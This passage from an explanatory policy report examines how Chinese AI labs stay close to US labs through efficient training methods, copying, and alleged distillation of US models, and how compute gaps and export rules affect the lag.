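Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and two of them are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the correct solutions and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO avoids the need for another large network, but it requires several answers per question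 and questions of suitable difficulty.

DeepSeek still used GRPO for V4. It trained separate specialists for mathematics, programming and other fields, and then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' predictions.

### New designs in 2026

In a standard language model, each layer adds its output to one running total, which all later layers read. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all changed this in their 2026 models. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that each layer in Moonshot's K3 can draw selectively on earlier layers. Alibaba's Qwen4 design has four running totals, with gates that control how layers read and write them. DeepSeek's V4 also keeps several totals, an idea that researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance had published earlier. DeepSeek found that ByteDance's version often made training unstable in models with many layers. DeepSeek's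 version requires each row and column of the table that mixes the totals to add up to 1, so the mixing cannot amplify the numbers from layer to layer.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have also changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights after each batch of training text. Both now use Muon, which the American programmer Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024. Muon evens out each adjustment so that a few strong directions don't dominate, and the model learns more from the same number of tokens. Moonshot adapted it for very large models and reported that K2 trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in errors, which can force a lab to repeat part of the training. DeepSeek then adopted Muon for V4 and cited Moonshot's work.

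Alibaba has added 328 billion parameters to Qwen4-Max in the form of lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. The tables let the model store more knowledge with little extra computation per token, because looking up an entry takes hardly any.

Moonshot estimates that its changes together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, meaning the same training compute produces a correspondingly better model. In August, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of its Qwen4 design. Alibaba reports that before post-training, the model beat an older Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on eight of 14 tests and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others. It used a third of the active parameters and a third of the training tokens, and therefore about a ninth of the training FLOP.

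### How fast methods improve

The two companies' figures are hard to reconcile as measures of progress. K3 came out a year after K2, so Moonshot's figure amounts to 2.5 times a year. Alibaba achieved its ninefold saving between two models released in 2026. But the older Qwen model may have been easy to improve on, because the last third of a very long training run usually adds less than the first. The figures also depend on the choice of tests.

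Estimates for the whole industry vary even more. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites studies in which the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 a year. To see what this means, take a model that a lab could train today only with ten times its present compute. If no one obtained any more chips, the time until better methods made up the difference would be

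log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years at the low end, and log 10 ÷ log 60 ≈ 0.56 years at the high end

That is about 25 months in one case and less than seven in the other. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei guessed a factor of about four a year, which would mean 20 months. Moonshot's 2.5 is lower than any of these numbers, although it probably leaves out much of the progress in post-training. It is not evidence that Moonshot improves its methods faster than the industry does.

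### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It kept the training method secret, but competitors could see that the approach worked. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) treats this as the most important information in the release. Researchers had long suspected that using more computation when answering would make models more capable, and now they had a proven result to aim for.

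DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model, R1-Lite, on 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview. The full R1 followed on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. By then Alibaba and Moonshot had reasoning models too. Matching o1-preview's performance took longer. By the SemiAnalysis measure, open models took 8.5 months to equal it, until the end of May 2025, when DeepSeek released an improved R1.

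Copying can be even faster for a lab with plenty of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. These intervals all start at the announcement, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier.

R1 also seems to have needed much less compute than o1. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and offers a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. This tenfold difference comes mainly from the base models, V3 and GPT-4o, rather than from the reasoning training. R1 is V3 with further training, and V3 alone took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for o1 likewise assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reasoning stage. GPT-4o came out seven months before V3, and at Amodei's rate of progress, that gap alone would explain a factor of more than two.

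The timing also helped the imitators. Amodei argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains. Any lab with a strong base model could afford that, and the step from V3 to R1 was probably very cheap. He expected this "crossover point" to pass as companies increased their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars. If he was right, the conditions for copying o1 were close to the best that imitators could expect.

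Academics had copied another breakthrough at about the same speed. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and a small academic team built an imitation, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2. It was less accurate, scoring 80 on a standard measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.

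### Does efficiency favour the follower?

A more efficient method helps a follower catch up only if the leader benefits less from it. If both labs double their efficiency, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold.

The case for a Chinese advantage is that scarcity makes engineers inventive. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, says that Chinese labs found ways to cut the calculations in attention "by an order of magnitude" because they had too few chips, while US labs at first used more compute. In the same article, Ameya Kanitkar of the measurement company Larridin reports that Chinese models handle around 75 percent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones.

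The labs' own papers support the first half of this story. DeepSeek estimates that V4's cache takes up only about 2 percent of the space that a common attention design would need for a million tokens. This shows that Chinese attention methods have become very efficient, but not that they are better than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because the baseline is a public design and the leading US labs don't disclose what they use. Kanitkar's cost figure has a similar weakness, since prices also depend on profit margins and model size. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model's reasoning about three to six months behind the frontier, despite its efficiency.

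In a 2025 essay, Amodei disputed that V3 was unusually efficient. His company had trained its leading model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nine to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. At a fourfold improvement per year, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. Amodei counted V3's weaker performance as another factor of two, so a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, an eighth would be just under $4 million. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for V3's final training run. Amodei called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" and said the novelty was that a Chinese company got there first.

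Amodei also thought that chip scarcity caused by export controls was not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. According to press reports, DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. He estimated that this was a third to a half of what the major US companies had.

Amodei runs a competing company and wrote the essay to defend the export controls. Outsiders cannot check what Sonnet cost. His calculation also depends heavily on the fourfold annual rate. At threefold a year, the expected saving would have been about five- or sixfold, roughly what DeepSeek achieved if Sonnet cost $30 million. Either way, V3 was at most slightly ahead of the trend.

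Epoch AI gives more general reasons to doubt that a lab short of compute can out-invent competitors that have more. It concedes that such a lab has a motive to try risky ideas, and that a leader may avoid them because a failed training run costs it far more. But testing ideas also takes compute, and AI companies use more of it for experiments than for final training runs. The leaders also pay junior researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The biggest advances of the past decade, including the Transformer (the design behind nearly all language models) and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

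Some methods also bring larger gains at larger scale, as the Transformer did. For example, a method might double efficiency in a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and quadruple it in a run of 10²⁵. If a follower used it in the smaller run and a leader used it in the larger one, the follower's run would match one of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without it, and the leader's would match one of 4 × 10²⁵. The gap in effective compute would grow from tenfold to twentyfold.

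Copying does not clearly favour the follower either, because the leaders copy as well. Arbel and Tokson recount that Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's methods after R1 appeared. Nvidia has trained models on DeepSeek's outputs, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). Researchers also move between labs in both directions. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them from doing their own research.

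Epoch AI's argument is stronger on invention than on copying. The leaders can adopt Chinese methods, but they probably gain less from copying because they already know most of what they need. A lab that is behind can skip the failed experiments that led to a method like o1's, though how much this saves is uncertain.

### Why copying cannot produce a lead

Effective compute is a convenient way to combine chips and methods:

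effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's training compute and methods that are four times as efficient. The leader's effective compute is then 40 times the follower's. If the follower copies every method, the ratio falls to ten, which is the difference in training compute. If both had equal training compute, copying every method would bring the follower level with the leader but not ahead.

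To overtake the leader, the follower needs methods that the leader lacks and that are good enough to make up for any shortage of chips. In this example, they would have to be more than ten times as efficient as the leader's. The leader must also fail to adopt them in time, which is unlikely while Chinese labs publish so much of their work.

Chinese companies could become more secretive, but so far they have kept only some of their work secret. Although Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, competitors can study its design in Flash-Next, the open preview from August, and in the small model from December, which also uses the Qwen4 architecture, according to TechNode. They are less likely to learn how Alibaba selected its data and did its post-training.

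A freeze would change who benefits from a new Chinese training method. At present, US labs can use the method to train a better model and restore their lead. If a rule stopped them from training better models, the method would help only Chinese labs, until they reached the limit. If the rule did not bind China, Chinese labs could exceed the limit.

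## Distillation from US models

Chinese labs copy US companies' methods and also learn from their finished models. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Some US officials believe this is the main reason Chinese models have come so close to the frontier. If they are right, a freeze could slow Chinese labs too, because the best models they distill from would stop improving.

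### How a student learns from a teacher

Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces distillation to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for recognising images and speech. The original technique also works for language models. At each step a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Training reduces

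loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the teacher gives "so" 60 percent, "therefore" 30 percent and "thus" 10 percent, a single example teaches the student how well each word fits.

A competitor that buys access to Claude or GPT normally gets only the finished text. If the text contains "so", the student learns to make "so" more likely and learns nothing about the other two words. It needs many more examples to pick up the same information. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, therefore prefers the term "synthetic data" for this kind of training, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

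The developer first chooses a skill, such as repairing software, and writes or generates thousands of prompts that require it. The teacher answers them. The developer then filters out the bad answers, for instance by running the code, comparing a mathematical result with a known solution, or having another model grade the answer. In the next step, called supervised fine-tuning, the student trains on the remaining answers by predicting them token by token, just as it learned from ordinary text.

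Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found a small example of distillation, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

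A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to labs short of computing power because one expensive query can be useful many times. Lambert similarly says that generating good training examples takes a lot of compute, so a lab that buys them from a US model is in effect using American chips. Chinese labs with more money than hardware can get extra compute this way.

### Why reinforcement learning still follows

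A student model trained only to imitate a teacher model still needs reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts. The teacher's answers are a poor substitute for those attempts because they don't show which of the student's behaviors lead to success. Lambert notes that generating the attempts takes up most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so the student's developer has to supply that compute.

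Distillation can make the practice more productive, however. DeepSeek's GRPO method, for example, learns nothing from a question if every answer in the group is wrong. Take a student that solves a certain kind of problem 1 percent of the time and writes eight answers to each. The chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 8 percent

If imitating a teacher first raises the student's success rate to 20 percent, the chance becomes

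1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83 percent

The student now learns from about ten times as many problems, with the same number of attempts.

This head start helps but isn't essential. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from its base model V3 by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero learned to reason without first imitating worked solutions, although its answers were harder to read and sometimes mixed languages. Reinforcement learning needs many varied tasks and reliable ways to check the answers. A teacher model can help write the tasks, but a lab still has to build the software its model trains in.

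### What the experiments found

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI lists their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on the science questions of GPQA:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
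| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student performed nearly as well as its teacher. The smallest kept most of the teacher's ability on the easier MATH problems but little of it on AIME, and on GPQA it scored only somewhat above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A small model cannot learn to do everything a large one can. Even the 32-billion-parameter model scored nine points below R1 on GPQA. It uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1, but R1 has 671 billion in total, which gives it much more room to store scientific facts.

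The fine-tuning itself was cheap. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, one pass through them with the 32-billion model takes

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about one four-thousandth of the compute for V3's main training. But it leaves out the compute for training the Qwen models beforehand and for generating R1's answers.

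Distillation saves far more compute on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI estimates that a model trained without distillation would need several times as much pre-training compute (the compute for the main phase of training) to match the distilled models on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more to match them on MATH. It suspects that results on single benchmarks exaggerate the general benefit.

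Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold reduction in tokens is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Epoch AI also looked at OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distils from its larger ones. Judging by their speed, the mini models may have several times fewer parameters, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. The mini models fall further behind on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

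From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation could make a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but probably not close it. For example, if distillation multiplied a lab's effective compute by three, a tenfold gap would shrink to about 3.3-fold. Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how labs with little compute keep up, ahead of inventing or copying better methods. The leading labs gain less from it because they have no stronger outside model to learn from, although they do distil their own models.

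Lambert reports many cases in which training on a teacher model's answers unexpectedly made the student worse. Finding out which data help a particular model takes research, and Chinese labs have probably become good at it.

### The accusations

In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training R1 on the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese start-up, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models without permission.

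Alibaba came next. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed a further 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to the company and its Qwen lab, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately comment. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the earlier campaigns. Extended to all four companies, his assumption gives these totals:

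| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |

For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contained 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks a lab could reasonably use ten times as much, so the amounts alleged for MiniMax and Alibaba are large enough to matter.

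Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, data attached to the requests, and reports from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model in question. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch. These details make the accusation credible, but outsiders cannot check the underlying records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

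In a White House memorandum on 23 April, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling US models on an industrial scale. He acknowledged that distillation could not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In July, a few days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

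Moonshot announced K3 only weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, so Fable's answers probably came too late to be used in K3's pre-training. They could still have helped with its post-training, since Anthropic's account of MiniMax shows how quickly a lab can switch to distilling a new model.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling US models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the charges. The agencies dated DeepSeek's campaigns to late 2024 and said it had distilled Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. They said Moonshot had collected millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025, and Z.ai billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They wrote that the Chinese government was likely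 aware of the campaigns, a weaker charge than saying it directed them.

The agencies also objected that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3 left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. But V3 came out in December 2024, so a distillation campaign that began late that year could have had little effect on its main training. The objection is stronger for later models, whose efficiency may be partly due to training on answers from models that US companies paid to develop.

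*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the Washington think tank SCSP, combines the figures from Anthropic's two disclosures, for a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts. SCSP describes these as allegations by Anthropic that nobody has independently verified, so its total is not a second source for them.

### Replies from Beijing and the labs

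None of the six firms responded to The Next Web's request for comment on the advisory, but the Chinese government has responded on their behalf several times. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (27 July 2026), a spokesperson said the accusations about K3 lacked any actual evidence. The spokesperson argued that Chinese models follow US ones too quickly for distillation to be the explanation, and that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

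The argument about speed is weak, because collecting answers and fine-tuning a model on them can take only weeks. The point about US companies has better support. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, notes that the American maker of the programming tool Cursor had built its latest product on an open model from Moonshot. Moonshot permits reuse of its published weights, so this differs from collecting answers against a provider's terms.

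After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials had used the same defence in private talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

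In the Chinese papers that Reuters reviewed, researchers described their own distillation of US models. Alibaba researchers wrote in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models. The papers don't establish how Alibaba, Moonshot or DeepSeek trained their flagship models.

### What the United States has done about it

The American response combines technical defences with threats of punishment. Anthropic has built software to look for suspicious patterns of use, shares its findings with other labs and checks some groups of customers more strictly. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers. Google now hides the reasoning of its Gemini models, probably for fear of distillation, according to Lambert.

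The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April. The bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that a presidential memorandum in June told military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation. In July the administration accused Moonshot of distillation while defending open-weight models in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that this distinction could let Washington act against Chinese firms without broadly restricting the open models that American businesses use.

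Enforcement is difficult because questions asked for distillation can look like any other questions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told O'Brien that finding them would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Toner warned senators that strict filters would also block legitimate customers. The September advisory recommended giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them, so a wrongly suspected customer would unknowingly get worse answers. Lambert considers a complete block almost impossible and thinks restricting chip sales would do much more.

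### How much of the progress it explains

Anthropic says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The three US agencies call distillation the core of how the six companies build their models. The US official who described the Chengdu talks to Reuters said Washington sees distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

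Toner agrees with the two insiders. She finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil US models, but thinks this is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they can follow so closely. She says distillation lets a lab speed up or skip some phases of development, mainly by supplying training data, but the lab must do everything else itself.

Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude negligible for a model of V4's size, but the volume alone doesn't prove this. By his estimate of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek could have collected up to 3.8 billion tokens, nearly as many as it had earlier used to teach reasoning to small Qwen models. But DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning teacher in R1, which it used for that work, so it had less to gain from Claude. Anthropic's count covers only Claude, and the federal agencies accuse DeepSeek of using three other model families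 as well.

Lambert accepts that the distilled data could have meaningfully improved Moonshot's and MiniMax's post-training. Writing in Interconnects, he still doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs, or that anyone could easily measure its effect on their lag. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, he judged that distillation had contributed relatively little at most, and credited Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and scale.

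The history of the gap is also consistent with distillation playing a limited role. SCSP's chart, drawn from Epoch AI's index, shows the US lead falling from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025. The federal agencies date the distillation campaigns from late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before them, and the gap widened while they were under way. It might have widened more without distillation, and earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed. SCSP warns that benchmark data cannot separate gains due to Chinese engineering from gains due to distillation.

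Chinese labs could gain a lot from distillation and still recover if they lost access to it. The newsletter Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs, describes distillation as a shortcut around a shortage of good data. US labs pay specialised companies for solutions written by engineers and other experts, and China has no comparable industry. The author thinks China could build one far more easily than it could build advanced chipmaking equipment, and so expects losing distillation entirely to be a temporary setback.

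He also expected independent start-ups to suffer most, because labs inside large technology companies have data from their other businesses. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba weakens that distinction, since the largest alleged campaign came from one of those large companies. But it doesn't show that Alibaba couldn't manage without Claude.

No one has observed how Chinese labs would fare if they could no longer distil US models. After Anthropic tightened its defences in February, the Chinese lag stayed at four to five months, judging by the release dates of the next leading models, but Anthropic says the distillation also continued. The evidence suggests that distillation saves Chinese labs a useful amount of time and compute, especially in programming and the use of software tools, but it doesn't show that distillation is the main cause of their progress.

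### Learning from a frozen teacher

If US companies stopped improving their models but kept selling access, Chinese labs could keep learning from them. The returns would shrink as the Chinese models improved. Suppose a US model solves 80 percent of a set of hard tasks and a Chinese model solves 40 percent, all of which the US model also solves. Out of 1,000 prompts, the US model would correctly answer 400 that the Chinese model could not. Once the Chinese model reached 76 percent, that number would fall to 40, and the developer would need ten times as many prompts to get the same amount of new material.

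Each new US model currently gives Chinese labs new answers to train on. MiniMax, for example, quickly switched to the new Claude. A freeze would end that, but it would also give the labs more time to learn from the same models. The answers they collected would not become outdated after a few months, and they could take the time to work out which ones help.

A student model can become somewhat better than its teacher. If the teacher solves a problem in one of ten attempts, the developer can train the student on only the successful attempt, and the student may learn to solve the problem more reliably than the teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. Going much further requires reinforcement learning or better pre-training, and the follower needs its own compute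 for either.

Access matters as much as the teacher's quality. US companies can keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, and a follower cannot train on answers from a model it cannot query. Weaker models from the same company can still help. Anthropic warned in its June letter that distilling Claude would speed up China's progress towards the abilities of Mythos Preview, which had only a limited release. The follower would also keep the answers it had already collected and could learn from other Chinese labs' open models.

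Lambert doubts that any leading lab will soon stop selling access to its models, because that business is too important. Under a freeze, however, labs might withhold their best models if governments treated them as dangerous or wanted to preserve the US lead. Chinese labs could then use distillation to approach the best model still on sale, but they would need their own research and chips to match the withheld ones.

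## The compute gap and what it does to the lag

Copied methods and distillation help a Chinese lab get more out of its chips, but it still has far fewer of them than its American competitors. This gap alone can keep it behind. Suppose two labs both triple their training compute every year, and the follower always has a third as much as the leader. The follower reaches the leader's current compute in a year, but by then the leader has tripled its own. The follower stays a year behind for as long as both keep growing at this rate.

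### How large the gap is

The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026). Dan Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Scott Alexander puts it at ten and growing in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15 percent, a ratio of five. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a ratio of roughly ten, but the shares in its chart, 77 and 12 percent, give 6.4.

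The estimates differ partly because some chips are hard to count. RAND says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of export rules. Together, the dies gave China as much computing power as about a million Nvidia H100 chips. Estimates of the number of smuggled chips are usually in the tens of thousands.

The gap between individual companies is smaller than the national one because many American companies share the US total. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. The gap is much larger between some pairs. The AI Futures Project estimates that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai)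 combined. A ratio of 3.5 therefore fits a rich company such as Alibaba better than a start-up.

China could narrow the compute gap between labs by pooling its chips. The AI Futures Project imagined a single Chinese national project with 10 percent of the world's compute, against 15 to 20 percent for the leading US company. The US company would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, which is the main reason the group's scenario put China just three to six months behind despite a fivefold national gap.

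### What a lab does with more chips

RAND compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products or sell them everywhere. U.S. companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their flagship models, so a Chinese lab with less compute can still train one competitive model by doing less of everything else.

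The compute gap still makes the training run itself harder. RAND estimated in 2025 that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which would use more electricity and make the work harder to divide. The gap affects experiments more, since they take up most of a lab's research compute. A lab with a third of the chips must test fewer ideas or test them in smaller models, where it is harder to tell whether a method will work at full scale.

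Labs have to divide their chips between research and serving customers. A lab that can serve more users earns more money, which it can spend on more chips and people. Wang writes that the American labs' much larger revenues, along with their compute, help them attract researchers from around the world, including many from China.

AI models now also do part of the research, and each running copy needs chips. A lab with 3.5 times the compute can run 3.5 times as many copies of an equally demanding model, and those copies can work on the next model around the clock.

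### From compute to research speed

Research does not speed up in proportion to compute. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and teams that work side by side partly duplicate each other's efforts. Parrack allows for this and estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both labs' models are equally capable. A square-root return gives the same figure:

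research speed ratio = (compute ratio)^α, and with α = 0.5, √3.5 ≈ 1.87

The exponent α measures how well research can be split up. At α = 1, doubling the compute doubles the speed, and at α = 0 extra compute is useless. To see how much depends on it, suppose that two labs start level, that all their progress comes from research at these speeds, and that the slower lab learns nothing from the faster one. After a year the slower lab has made 12 ÷ (speed ratio) months' worth of the leader's progress, and the rest of the year is its lag:

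| α | Research speed with 3.5 times the compute | Lag after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 3.8 months |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 5.6 months |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 7.0 months |
| 1.0 | 3.5 times | 8.6 months |

In this model the lag would grow by the same amount every year, so after two years at α = 0.5, Chinese labs would be almost a year behind. But the real lag has stayed fairly steady. If Parrack's estimate is about right, Chinese labs have been getting nearly half of their progress from diffusion (everything they gain from the leaders' work). Alternatively, extra compute speeds up research less than the square root implies.

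There is little direct evidence for any value of α. The AI Futures Project modelled a related case in which AI multiplies the number of top researchers by 1,000 while compute stays the same. Progress became only 25 times as fast, slightly less than the square root of 1,000 (about 32). The group concluded that even two to four times as much research talent in China would barely matter next to the American lead in chips. But if the same curve held for small increases, four times the talent would make research about 1.9 times as fast, as much as Parrack expects from the American compute edge. The stronger objection is that China may have no such advantage in talent, because US labs recruit worldwide.

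### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI concludes that better methods and distillation together shrink the gap but probably don't close it. A lab that wants only a few narrow skills could save much more compute. Epoch AI also doesn't rule out that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could shrink the gap further.

This verdict fits the measured lag fairly well. If distillation reduces a tenfold compute gap to 3.3-fold, about half the gap remains when measured on a logarithmic scale. Alexander's rule of thumb equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the remaining gap would mean a lag of six to 12 months. The Chinese lag in 2026 is at or slightly below the bottom of this range.

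### The remote-access rule

Export controls kept many Nvidia chips out of China, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally use them abroad. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, explains that US law did not restrict cloud companies' sales of computing power to Chinese customers. Moonshot was reportedly looking for such a supplier in Europe.

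A new US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American users.

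"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. If each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, they would take about four months to do the main training of DeepSeek-V3 and a year to do that of V4-Pro. The limit is therefore low enough to stop labs from training most flagship models in rented data centres without a licence. Data centres that share their workload count as one, but a lab might still rent small clusters at unconnected sites for experiments.

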